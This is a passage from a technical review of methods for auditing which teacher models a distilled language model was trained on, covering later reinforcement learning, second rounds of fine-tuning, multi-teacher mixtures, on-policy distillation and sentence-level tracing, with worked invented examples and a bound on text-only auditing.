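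Each method chose a teacher from ten candidates, using 200 prompts from each of four collections, two of maths problems and two of everyday requests. SCOUT compares grammatical patterns in the text, and DistillDetect measures how token probabilities have changed since a reference checkpoint. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method attributed to R1.

| Method | OMI (maths) | s1 (maths) | OASST1 (conversation) | Dolly (conversation) |
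|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, reference from after distillation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PoS Templates | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as a judge of style | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as a judge of style | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

On maths problems, R1's influence is still easy to find after reinforcement learning, even for a general-purpose language model that simply compares writing styles. With the right reference, DistillDetect chose R1 on 94% of individual OMI maths prompts, compared with 71% for SCOUT.

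On everyday requests, every method except SCOUT fails for most of the models. More prompts would not help DistillDetect, because its errors are systematic. Jang and colleagues found that it attributed all twelve models to R1 in about 5% of random sets of five OASST1 prompts, and in no set of 50 or more. A likely reason for the errors is that the reference is a base model for maths, so the difference between the reference and the released model includes everything the released model learned about holding a conversation. This may favour a candidate that had nothing to do with the distillation. Rawat and colleagues had a similar problem when they used base models as references for instruction-tuned students.

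SCOUT would have failed here too without its calibration. When the researchers ranked the candidates by raw distance on the Dolly prompts, they never got all twelve models right, however many prompts they used. With calibration, SCOUT identified R1 for an average of 11.7 of the twelve models using five Dolly prompts, and for all twelve using 50. On OMI, it averaged 10.7 with five prompts and needed 100 to get all twelve right.

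A method that always answered "R1" would also score 12 out of 12, so the researchers included the two Qwen2.5-Math base models as controls. SCOUT chose a candidate other than R1 for both models on all four collections, which shows that it doesn't always answer "R1". However, two base models are an easy control. A harder one would be a reasoning model that had undergone similar reinforcement learning without being trained on R1's text.

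The experiment also tested only teacher identification. Jang and colleagues did not test whether SCOUT would abstain on the descendants if R1 were removed from the candidates. The published thresholds for SCOUT's margin come from newly distilled students and may not suit models trained for months afterward.

### A reference from the wrong point in the history

DistillDetect's result on maths problems fell from 12 out of 12 to 3 out of 12 when the reference was the distilled student instead of the base model. This follows from how the score works. For any text, the total fall in loss since the base model is the sum of the falls in each stage:

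$$\ell_{S^{(0)}}-\ell_{S^{(2)}}=\underbrace{\big(\ell_{S^{(0)}}-\ell_{S^{(1)}}\big)}_{\text{distillation}}+\underbrace{\big(\ell_{S^{(1)}}-\ell_{S^{(2)}}\big)}_{\text{later training}}$$

An auditor who uses $S^{(1)}$ as the reference measures only the second part, which contains no distillation from R1 for ten of the twelve models. Here is an invented example:

| Text | Loss under $S^{(0)}$ | Loss under $S^{(1)}$ | Loss under $S^{(2)}$ | Score with reference $S^{(0)}$ | Score with reference $S^{(1)}$ |
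|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's responses | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Another candidate's responses | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

R1 scores far higher than the other candidate teachers when the base model is the reference, but not when the distilled student is. In the second case another candidate scores higher, even though the released model assigns R1's text a much higher probability than the base model did.

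An auditor can easily make this mistake in good faith. A group that builds on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may properly list it as the base model in its documentation, and the auditor may then use it as the reference. Auditors should therefore find out how the reference model was made before relying on the score.

A late reference can also show roughly when a model changed. Rawat and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025, using QwQ-32B-Preview from November 2024 as the reference. R1, released in January 2025, ranked first on both sets of maths prompts, clearly ahead of the next candidate. The dates are consistent with Alibaba using R1's outputs between the two releases. But the comparison can't reveal a teacher whose influence was already complete in the preview. Rawat and colleagues treat the finding as preliminary, since the model may have had several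 teachers and the candidates may have learned from one another.

If several old releases still exist, an auditor can run the test on each successive pair. The interval scores add up to the score for the whole period, so splitting the test this way loses no evidence and shows which interval had most of the change.

### The signature through thirteen training sequences

The twelve descendants give a view of the start and end of training. To see what happens in between, Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen sequences of public checkpoints, in which developers had released a model after each stage:

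| Main teacher | Models | Training after the first SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OLMo 2 (7B, 13B and 32B), OLMoE 1B-7B | Preference optimization, then reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) | Preference optimization, then reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Skywork-OR1 32B, AceReason 14B | Reinforcement learning |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 7B | Reinforcement learning, SFT on QwQ's and its own responses, reinforcement learning again |
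| QwQ-32B-Preview | Sky-T1 32B | Preference optimization |
| GLM-4.6 | DeepDive (4B and 30B-A3B) | Reinforcement learning |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | Merlinite 7B | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback |

At each checkpoint $S^{(\ell)}$, the researchers measured how much closer the model was to its known teacher $T$ than to the other candidates on average. Recall that a lower SCOUT score $Z$ means greater closeness. With $K$ candidates, the average lead is

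$$G_T(S^{(\ell)})=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{T'\ne T}\Big[Z(S^{(\ell)},T')-Z(S^{(\ell)},T)\Big]$$

and the quantity of interest is $\Delta G_T=G_T(S^{(\ell)})-G_T(S^{(0)})$, the change since before distillation. If the lead was 0.5 in the base model, 2.0 after distillation and 1.6 after reinforcement learning, $\Delta G_T$ would be 1.5 and then 1.1. The later training would have weakened the signature but left most of it in place.

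$\Delta G_T$ was positive in all 68 measurements, 26 from the checkpoints right after distillation and 42 from the 21 later checkpoints, each tested with two sets of maths prompts. It was also positive for all twelve descendants of R1's students. A descendant's lead towards R1 was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than that of the student it was built on. It was larger for seven of the twelve on OMI but only three on s1.

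Reinforcement learning plausibly leaves a teacher's style mostly intact, because the model trains on text it wrote itself and a reward for correct answers does little to change its phrasing. The number of later stages may therefore matter less than what they contain, even for a recipe as long as *Rufus-Air*'s.

The 68 successes out of 68 are weaker evidence than they might seem. A positive $\Delta G_T$ shows only that the teacher's lead over the average candidate has grown since the base model, not that SCOUT would rank the teacher first. Calculating it also requires knowing the teacher in advance. Besides the teacher in the table, other models contributed to each training mixture. OLMo 2, for example, might have moved towards GPT-4o partly because it learned to answer like a chat assistant, while several of the other candidates were reasoning models with a very different style.

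### A second round of SFT on another teacher's responses

The results change when later training includes another teacher's text. To measure how much evidence of the first teacher survives, Jang and colleagues took 18 students that had already been distilled once, using three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, three teachers and two sets of training prompts. They then gave each student a second round of SFT on 800 responses from each of the other two teachers separately, for a total of 36 runs. As a control, they also gave each student a second round with its original teacher.

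SCOUT began to identify the second teacher early in the second round of training. It did so in 16 of the 36 runs after 5% of the round, 29 after 10%, 33 after 15%, and all 36 from 25% onwards. Its result did not change for any of the 18 controls, so the change came from the new teacher's text and not from additional training alone.

The first teacher might still have left weaker traces that the second teacher's stronger ones merely outranked. The researchers checked this in a separate experiment with 18 runs, covering every ordered pair of the three teachers on each of the three base models, with 1,000 responses in the second round. They removed the second teacher from the candidate pool, recalculated the scores, and looked at whether SCOUT now chose the first teacher from the three remaining candidates:

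| Share of the second round completed | Runs in which SCOUT recovered the first teacher |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18/18 |
| 2% | 18/18 |
| 5% | 15/18 |
| 100% | 6/18 |
| Guessing | 6/18 |

By the end, SCOUT did no better than guessing, but its choices may not have been random. It may have chosen the remaining candidate whose writing was most like the second teacher's, which would also be right only some of the time. In a real audit, this could lead to a confident accusation against a model that had no part in either round.

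The other methods also moved towards the second teacher. This table shows how many of the same 18 runs each method attributed to the second teacher when it was still in the pool:

| Method | 2% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistillDetect | 0 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| PoS Templates | 0 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| SCOUT | 0 | 7 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 18 |

DistillDetect shifted to the second teacher a little more slowly and ended up naming it in 14 of 18 runs. Its reference was the base model from before both rounds, so its score reflected both, but the second teacher still usually scored highest. It did not necessarily name the first teacher in the other four runs, because the pool contained two more candidates.

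A checkpoint saved between the two rounds would solve much of this problem. Comparing it with the base model would show what the first round changed, and comparing it with the final model would show what the second changed. Old copies of a model can therefore be more useful than a better test of the current one, so an auditor who expects a dispute has reason to save each release, or at least its answers to a fixed set of prompts.

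These percentages may not hold for larger models. The students were small, and the second round of training was about as large as the first. If a developer distilled a model on a million responses and later fine-tuned it on a few thousand from another source, the first teacher might remain detectable for much longer. Conversely, an audit of the largest K2-Horizon model's current text could well identify the two teachers from its final SFT and miss the models that contributed to its pretraining.

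Still, the experiment gives auditors reason not to rule out the first teacher when a test identifies the second, even if the test is correct. If the second teacher is not among the candidates, a match with another model is weak evidence of which model taught the student first.

### How much text can reveal about a model's history

Jang and colleagues also derive a limit that applies to every test based on text alone. Suppose that two histories are equally likely. In one, the student trained on responses from A and then from B, and in the other, only on responses from B. The auditor collects the student's answers to a fixed set of prompts and has to decide which history is the true one. Balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of the auditor's success rates under the two histories, and

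$$\text{BA}\le\frac{1+\text{TV}}{2}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of answers, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers under the two histories. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the two histories never lead to the same answers.

The proof is short. Any decision rule divides the possible answers into those for which the auditor chooses the first history, a set called $Q$, and all the rest. If $P_1(Q)$ and $P_2(Q)$ are the probabilities of getting answers in $Q$ under each history, then

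$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12P_1(Q)+\tfrac12\big(1-P_2(Q)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(P_1(Q)-P_2(Q)\big)$$

and the difference in the last bracket cannot exceed TV.

With a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, no text-only auditor can exceed 60% accuracy. For example, suppose the most revealing set of answers has a probability of 55% under the first history and 35% under the second. An auditor who chooses the first history when such answers appear, and the second otherwise, is right 55% of the time under the first history and 65% under the second, for an average of 60%.

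The TV in this formula refers to everything the auditor collects, not to a single answer, so two histories that are hard to distinguish from one answer can be easy to distinguish from many. If a telltale phrase appeared in 55% of individual answers under one history and 35% under the other, then out of 200 independent answers, about 110 would contain it under the first history and about 70 under the second. An auditor could then tell the histories apart more than 99% of the time.

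The bound describes what follows if two training histories produce similar text. It doesn't show that they do, so it doesn't prove that later training erases a teacher's influence. Jang and colleagues did not estimate TV for their students. SCOUT's failure to recover the first teacher does not show that TV was small, because SCOUT uses only grammatical patterns from the first 2,000 characters of each response. Another method might find evidence in the vocabulary or later in the text.

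The bound also depends on the prompts. The first teacher's influence could in principle survive on subjects that the second round didn't cover, and prompts on those subjects would then give a larger TV. The bound doesn't apply to an auditor who has more than the current model's text, such as an old checkpoint or the teacher's access logs.

### When the teacher grades the student's own text

So far, the student has trained on text generated by the teacher. Micius-Flash and Motif 3 instead learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher grades it token by token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two approaches using students with the same starting checkpoint and the same teacher, so only the model that generates the training text differs.

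Micius-Flash's loss is one version of the general form in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026). That form is the distance between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities, averaged over the student's response. For example, if the student has written "So the total" and gives "is" a probability of 40%, while the teacher gives it 70%, training raises the student's probability for "is".

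This kind of training can happen at various stages. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses it in mid-training, before the usual SFT and reinforcement learning. The student continues passages from a pretraining corpus for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher gives feedback on the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step. Any evidence of the teacher would then have to survive all of post-training.

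On-policy distillation undermines an assumption behind DistillDetect and SCOUT, which were tested on students that had imitated a teacher's responses. An on-policy student may still learn the teacher's preferences, but only within text it was already likely to write. Its loss on the teacher's responses may not fall much, and it may never produce the teacher's usual openings or headings. Pairs of students like those in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* would be a good way to measure how much this affects an audit.

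The closest evidence comes from two studies of membership inference. In *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026), each training example was a problem with a reference answer. The teacher received both, but the student received only the problem. The researchers trained 15 students on maths, medical questions or programming, then tried to distinguish each student's training problems from similar problems it hadn't trained on.

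The student's loss on the reference answer was almost useless. For one maths student, the AUROC was 0.516, and for all 15 it lay between 0.50 and 0.56. The student had never trained to reproduce those answers, so there was little reason for their loss to fall. Lu and colleagues therefore looked at new text from the student instead:

1. Train eight comparison models by the same procedure on similar data, leaving out the examples under investigation.
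2. Show the student a problem with its reference answer and let it write eight new solutions.
3. For each token in those solutions, take the student's log-probability and subtract the highest log-probability that any comparison model gives it.
4. Average these gaps, counting the positive ones in full and the negative ones at a small fraction of their value.

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the comparison models give it at most 0.45, the gap is $\log(0.60/0.45)\approx0.29$. In the maths experiment, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, which explains why a plain average over the same kind of text had an AUROC of just 0.502. But about 83% of the tokens with the largest gaps came from problems that the student had trained on.

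This method had an average AUROC of 0.875 over the 15 students, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each student. When Lu and colleagues applied the existing methods to the same newly sampled text, the best reached 0.826. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing the student's own writing instead of a fixed answer, and the new scoring rule added less. A version that used no token probabilities, only whether the student's most likely next token matched the sampled one, still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

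The other study, *OP-Print* (Li and Wang, 2026), concerns self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student itself or a saved copy of it, given extra information such as a worked demonstration or feedback on the student's attempt (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026). Li and Wang trained three Qwen3 models on 500 maths problems each and tried to distinguish those problems from 500 others. Standard tests based on token probabilities again did about as well as guessing, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.53.

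Li and Wang instead measured how much the model's predictions changed when they showed it the reference solution. The change should be smaller on problems from its training, because the model should already have absorbed some of what the solution adds. The signal was real but weak, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.61. In a test that used only the model's text output, they cut off its solutions partway, had it finish each one several times, and checked how similar the endings were. Endings were slightly more consistent for problems it had trained on, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.58.

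Neither study identifies a teacher. Lu and colleagues assume the tester already knows the teacher, the base model and the training settings, and Li and Wang's experiments have no outside teacher. One of Lu and colleagues' results also suggests that their test does not specifically need the teacher's own writing. On the maths student, solutions written by the teacher or by two unrelated models worked about as well as the student's own, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.92.

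An auditor could try to adapt the method by training comparison models through on-policy distillation from each candidate teacher, then checking which teacher's students the suspect most resembles. These models would be the on-policy counterpart of Chen and Du's shadow models. The auditor would need token probabilities from every candidate, but a developer would have needed the same access to any candidate it used as a teacher in this form of on-policy distillation.

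## Testing a model that had several teachers at once

The students in those experiments learned from one teacher at a time. A developer can also mix responses from several models in one dataset, as the K2 Team did for K2-Horizon's final round of SFT. Even if every teacher leaves clear traces, an auditor may identify only some of them, or none, because the usual decision rules are designed to find a single candidate that stands out from the rest.

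### Where the one-teacher assumption enters

The method of Rawat and colleagues scores each candidate separately, so computing the scores doesn't require assuming a single teacher. A candidate's score depends only on how far the student's loss on that candidate's text has fallen since the reference checkpoint. The auditor assumes a single teacher when turning the scores into a verdict. To identify the teacher, the auditor picks the candidate with the highest score, which identifies only one. To decide whether there was a teacher at all, the auditor checks whether the gap between the top two scores exceeds a threshold. Rawat and colleagues reason that a candidate that clears the threshold against its closest competitor would generally clear it against every weaker one, but if there were two teachers, the closest competitor is probably the other teacher.

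Here is an invented example with three candidates and a threshold of 0.067, the value that Rawat and colleagues fitted to their controlled students:

| Actual teachers | Candidates tested | A's score | B's score | C's score | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | A |
| A and B | A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 | None |
| A and B | A, C | 0.20 | not tested | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |

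When A and B both taught the student and both are in the pool, the margin between them is too small for the auditor to report a finding. If the auditor leaves B out, C becomes the runner-up, and the auditor reports a finding that names only A. That finding is true but incomplete, and it looks the same as a finding about a student that had one teacher.

A more complete candidate pool can therefore make a correct finding disappear. A developer accused of distilling from A could get the finding withdrawn by suggesting that the auditor add B to the candidates. More probe prompts would not help, because the true margin is about 0.03 and a larger sample would only confirm it. The test also requires the same candidate to win on two sets of prompts, so if A wins on one set and B on the other, it misses both teachers, however large the margins are.

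Counting wins has a similar problem, and the result depends heavily on how the auditor counts. Suppose B's scores have the same distribution as A's, shifted down by 0.03. If the auditor sorts each candidate's scores and compares them rank by rank, A wins every comparison against B and looks like the only teacher. If the auditor instead compares scores on each prompt, and A's lead is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.30, A wins on about 108 of 200 prompts and B on about 92 (assuming that C never wins). With three candidates, chance would give each about 67, so both have significantly more wins than expected. Of these methods, only the prompt-by-prompt count shows that there may be two teachers. But a candidate that wasn't a teacher can also beat chance in that count, just by resembling the student more than C does.

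SCOUT, the text-only method of Jang and colleagues, has the same weakness, because it also requires a minimum gap to the runner-up.

### Why scores are not shares of the training data

Scores of 0.20 for A and 0.17 for B don't show that the mixture was 54% A and 46% B, because each score measures the change in loss on a different text, and the scores need not add up to a fixed total. If A and B write alike, training on either one's output lowers the loss on both texts, so each could score nearly as high in a mixture as it would alone.

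There is also a mathematical reason. Suppose a student learned a mixture perfectly, so that it answers as A would with probability $w$ and as B would otherwise. The probability it assigns to a response by A is then at least $w$ times the probability that A assigns to it. For a response $y$ of $n$ tokens, this means that

$$\ell_S(x,y)\ \le\ \ell_A(x,y)+\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{w}$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_A$ are the losses under the student and under A itself. If A supplied half the data and the response has 500 tokens, the last term is only 0.0014. If A supplied 1%, it is 0.009. In both cases A's score would be almost the same as if A had been the only teacher. The student is uncertain at the beginning about whose style to use, but once the text begins with "## Step 1", it can continue in Llama's style with full confidence.

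Real students learn imperfectly, and a teacher with a small share of the training data gives them fewer examples to learn from, so that teacher's score will usually be lower. But the score is unlikely to be proportional to the share. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, the right teacher already ranked first after 32 examples.

Teachers can also be easier to detect in one kind of test than in another. GPT-OSS-120B stood out more in token probabilities, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct more in grammar. A student that trained equally on both might therefore look like GPT-OSS's student in one test and Llama's in the other. An auditor could easily mistake this disagreement for an error in one of the tests, even though both are correct.

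Counting how many of the student's own responses match each teacher's style would come closer to measuring the teachers' shares. The perfect student above would answer as A does in a share $w$ of cases, so an auditor who could recognise each style could estimate $w$ from the count. But the count would apply only to the kind of prompt the auditor used. Real students may also blend two styles in one response, and later reinforcement learning could favour whichever style more often leads to correct answers.

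### What tests of real mixtures have found

X-Coder, a family of models for competitive programming, illustrates how complicated a real mixture can be. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, describe training data that five outside models helped to make:

| Outside model | Contribution |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Extracted programming concepts from existing code |
| o3-mini | Wrote new tasks that combine these concepts |
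| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Wrote solutions, and inputs for testing them |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Wrote solutions |
| GPT-5 | Attempted the tasks, so that the developers could discard those it always failed |

The developers generated about eight solutions for each of 200,000 tasks. They ran the solutions on the test inputs and treated the most common output for each input as correct. For each task, they kept the solution that passed the most tests. Each task in the SFT data therefore has a solution by either R1 or Qwen3, and the proportions depend on whose solutions passed more tests.

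A model whose solution was not chosen could still influence the data, because its output counted in the vote. When Wu and colleagues tested the voting on existing tasks with known answers, the most common output was correct 89.9% of the time with four solutions from R1, and 92.6% of the time with two from R1 and two from Qwen3. An auditor would find almost no trace of o3-mini, which wrote the tasks, because its text appeared only in the prompts and the student was trained only to reproduce the solutions.

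Rawat and colleagues tested a version of X-Coder built on Qwen3-8B. They report a "teacher-specific signal" even though they used maths probes on a student trained on code. This is encouraging for audits where the training subject is unknown, but it doesn't show that the method can find two teachers. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B wrote the solutions, but only DeepSeek-R1 was among the ten candidates, so the test could have identified at most one of them. The invented example has the same problem when B is missing from the pool.

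Jang and colleagues measured two known teachers of one student, Dream-7B. It is a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its instruction data contain responses from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As they had for the thirteen training sequences, they calculated how much closer the student was, on average, to each teacher than to the other 12 candidates. Its lead towards both teachers grew with instruction tuning. On both sets of maths prompts, the two leads were also larger than the base model's in four models that other developers had made from Dream-7B. One of the four, SARDI, had further training on responses from GPT-4o-mini, which might account for its closeness to GPT-4o, but the result was the same for the other three.

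This shows that a student can move towards two teachers at once, and that the pattern doesn't depend on generating text from left to right. It is weaker evidence that an auditor could have discovered the two teachers, since a growing lead isn't enough to identify them.

A rise is also less surprising because each candidate's lead is measured against the others. The 13 leads always add up to zero, so if some fall, others have to rise. As with OLMo 2, learning to answer like a chat assistant could account for some of the rise. To show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are special, one would need to check that their leads grew more than those of the other chat models in the pool.

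A controlled experiment that trained students on several teachers' responses in known proportions would be much more informative, but Rawat and colleagues, Jang and colleagues, and Chen and Du did not run one. The closest experiment is Shi and colleagues' work on image classifiers, which varied how much weight a single teacher had relative to the true labels.

Rawat and colleagues' design could easily be extended by having a second teacher write 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,000 training examples. The main result would be the smallest share at which the second teacher's score rises above its score at 0%. The experiment would be worth running both with teachers assigned to prompts at random and with each teacher covering its own subject, since an auditor might find it much easier to separate teachers that cover different subjects.

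### When one model rewrites another's text

Two models can also contribute to the same response. For example, model A writes a solution, model B rephrases it, and the student trains only on B's version. K2-Horizon's pretraining data include Qwen3 solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rephrased. Rawat and colleagues leave open whether their method would point to A, B, a mixture of the two or neither. They expect the result to depend on how much of A's style and structure survives the rephrasing.

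B seems the more likely result after heavy rewriting, because token probabilities and grammatical patterns both depend mainly on wording. Light paraphrasing may preserve more of A. Sun and colleagues' classifier could usually still identify the original author after another model had rephrased the text. Chen and Du found that paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning weakened the evidence of distillation but did not hide it. But they tested only for the original teacher, so their result doesn't show whether the paraphrasing model would have scored higher.

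"Neither" is also a realistic outcome because of how auditors collect text. An auditor sends B a maths problem and collects its solution, but in the developer's pipeline B rewrote someone else's solutions, for example as dialogues between a teacher and a pupil. GPT-OSS writes terse notes when it solves a problem, and these don't look much like such a dialogue. B's solutions would then match the training data poorly even though B wrote all of that data.

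An auditor who suspects rewriting could treat the whole pipeline as a candidate by sending each probe prompt to A, having B rewrite the answer, and scoring the result. Comparing "A rewritten by B" with "C rewritten by B" would show whether A's contribution is still detectable, since the rewriter is the same in both. But ten models can form 90 pipelines of a writer and a different rewriter, and the auditor would also have to guess what instructions the rewriter received. This test is probably practical only when other evidence, such as the student's documentation, has already narrowed the choice.

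### Testing each candidate separately

The most direct remedy for the runner-up problem is to stop comparing the candidates with each other. For each candidate $k$, the auditor would ask whether its score is higher than one would expect if the student had not trained on its responses:

$$u_k=\frac{f_k-m_k}{s_k}$$

Here $f_k$ is candidate $k$'s score for the suspect, and $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that candidate's scores for control students that did not train on its responses. Suppose that in the invented example each candidate's scores for these students have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Then $u$ is 5 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, and the auditor can report both A and B. Leaving B out of the pool no longer changes the result for A.

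Chen and Du's test with shadow models already has this form. SCOUT only partly has it, because it estimates what is normal for a candidate from the rest of the pool, and its decision still depends on the runner-up.

The choice of control students matters more when the candidate teachers are closely related. If A was certainly a teacher and the audit is testing whether B was too, the controls should be students trained on A alone. In the example, B scores 0.05 for a student of A alone, so 0.17 is strong evidence that B contributed. If B's text resembled A's, students of A alone might give B 0.15, and 0.17 would then be very weak evidence. An audit using controls trained only on human answers would not account for this similarity and would falsely accuse B.

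Testing each candidate separately also raises the chance of a false accusation. If an auditor tests ten candidates, none of which was a teacher, and each test has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 40% when the tests are independent. The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits this chance but requires more control students. Training them is manageable for open models of a few billion parameters. For a frontier model, an auditor would have to use small control students and hope that they behave enough like the suspect.

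### Looking at subjects and responses one by one

Developers often choose different teachers for different subjects, and an average over all subjects can hide this. Here is another invented example, in which A supplied the maths data and B the code:

| Probe prompts | A's score | B's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Code | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

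An auditor who tests each subject separately finds both teachers without changing the decision rule. The rule requires two sets of prompts to lead to the same candidate, so the auditor needs two sets for each subject. If one set contained maths and the other code, they would lead to different teachers, and the rule would reject this student.

The difference between subjects may be smaller in practice. When Rawat and colleagues tested their maths students on programming tasks, the true teacher still won 98.8% of the sorted comparisons. If a maths teacher's influence extends this far into code, it could compete there with the influence of the model that supplied the code data. The code teacher would probably still win on code, but nobody has shown this for a student with both teachers. Testing each subject separately would also not help with X-Coder, whose two main teachers wrote solutions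 to the same kind of task.

For such a student, the auditor could look at individual responses. If the student learned two styles and uses one at a time, its responses should fall into two groups. Suppose that 110 of 200 responses are 0.30 from A's profile and 0.60 from B's, and that these distances are reversed for the other 90. The average distances, 0.435 from A and 0.465 from B, suggest no clear teacher, but the individual distances show the two groups.

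SCOUT already calculates a distance for every response, so checking whether the responses form groups would take almost no extra computation. The auditor could have the student answer each prompt several times to rule out that the prompts cause the grouping. A student that sometimes uses A's style and sometimes B's for the same prompt has probably learned both, though its base model may already have used one of the styles before distillation.

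### Tracing individual sentences

An even finer approach looks for the origin of each sentence. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed one in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* to test whether distilled models still behave like their teachers on new problems. The researchers split the distilled model's answer into sentences and calculate the probability of each sentence under three models: the teacher, the distilled model, and the student before distillation. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long sentences are not at a disadvantage. For example, a sentence whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 gets $(0.9\times0.5\times0.4)^{1/3}\approx0.56$.

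Let $p_T$, $p_D$ and $p_S$ be the probabilities under the teacher, the distilled model and the original student. The method uses two thresholds, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and applies these rules in order:

1. If all three probabilities are within $\alpha$ of each other, the sentence is shared.
2. If $p_T-p_S>\beta$, it comes from the teacher.
3. If $p_S-p_T>\beta$, it comes from the original student.
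4. Otherwise it is boosted, which means that the teacher and the original student found it about equally probable and distillation changed its probability, usually upwards.

These invented cases use $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.10$:

| Original student | Teacher | Distilled model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | Shared |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Teacher |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Student |
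| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Boosted |

Liu and colleagues applied this to two students of DeepSeek-R1 and to LIMO-v2, a model distilled from several teachers on only 800 examples. The test problems came from a mathematics competition and a set of difficult science questions. On average, more than 70% of the sentences at a given position in the answer were teacher or boosted sentences. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where the models analyse the problem and plan a solution. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that the grammatical signal is strongest there. In the two R1 students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones, so distillation seems to strengthen some of a student's own unhelpful habits.

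For LIMO-v2, the researchers repeated the analysis with different teachers, one at a time, so the same sentence could count as a teacher sentence for more than one model. But the analysis began with known teachers and was meant to explain what the student had learned. An auditor would find it harder to discover unknown teachers, because many reasoning models, including ones that had no part in the training, would assign a higher probability to "Wait, let me check that again" than an ordinary student does.

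Subtracting $p_S$ does not solve this, because $p_S$ for any given sentence is the same for every candidate. The comparison therefore depends only on which candidate gives the student's text the highest probability. Rawat and colleagues' reversed measurement made nearly the same comparison on whole responses, and it often failed. Each candidate would need its own baseline, such as the probability it gives to similar sentences written by models it certainly didn't teach.

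With that correction, sentence tracing could show, for instance, that a student opens its solutions like one teacher and checks them like another, which averages over whole responses cannot show. The auditor would need each candidate teacher's token probabilities for text the student wrote, which in practice limits the method to candidates with public weights.

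## Telling a direct teacher from its relatives

Two unrelated teachers leave different traces, so an auditor has a chance of finding both. It is harder when one of them learned from the other. Suppose that model B trained on the outputs of model A, and that a student resembles both. The student could have any of these histories, where an arrow means that text from one model went into the training of the next:

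| What the student learned from | Path of the text |
|---|---|
| A | A → student (and separately A → B) |
| B | A → B → student |
| Both | A → student, and A → B → student |
| A dataset that A or B wrote | A or B → dataset → student |

In the first history, the student resembles B only because both had the same teacher. In the last, the student's developer may never have sent a prompt to either model. If the text is the same, no test of the student's behaviour can distinguish that history from direct collection, because training on the same responses gives the same model whether the developer collected them from the teacher or downloaded them.

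### How long the chains are

Adhikesaven and colleagues built a system called ModSleuth to reconstruct such chains from public documents. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, does the reading:

1. It collects the official documents for a release, such as technical reports, descriptions of models and datasets, and code.
2. It lists every model and dataset they mention and works out which names refer to the same thing. "Olmo 3 32B" could mean several checkpoints, so ModSleuth keeps the name vague until other evidence settles it.
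3. It records each dependency with a description and a supporting excerpt, and rejects any without evidence.
4. It repeats the process for the models and datasets it has found, then for the ones that those depend on, and so on.

The researchers first tried to do this by hand. After many hours on a single model, they still did not have a reasonably complete list.

On four well-documented releases, ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a second check confirmed: 613 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, 305 for Olmo 3, 98 for SmolLM3 and 44 for DR Tulu, a model for research questions. GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of the general-purpose systems that got the task as a single prompt, found 314. The longest chains, which led to two versions of Olmo 3, had eight steps. The dependencies include datasets and benchmarks as well as models, so 1,060 is not the number of teachers. Claude models did both the extraction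 and the checking, so they may have made the same mistakes in both.

A model can have a teacher that its paper doesn't name. DR Tulu, for example, probably trained on text by Claude. The main text of its paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models, but an appendix mentions further data from ScholarQA, a system that answers questions about scientific literature. ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default, though whoever generated the data could have changed that setting. An auditor who found Claude's style in DR Tulu would probably be right that the text came from Claude, but could easily make the mistake of thinking that the developers got it from Claude directly rather than through ScholarQA.

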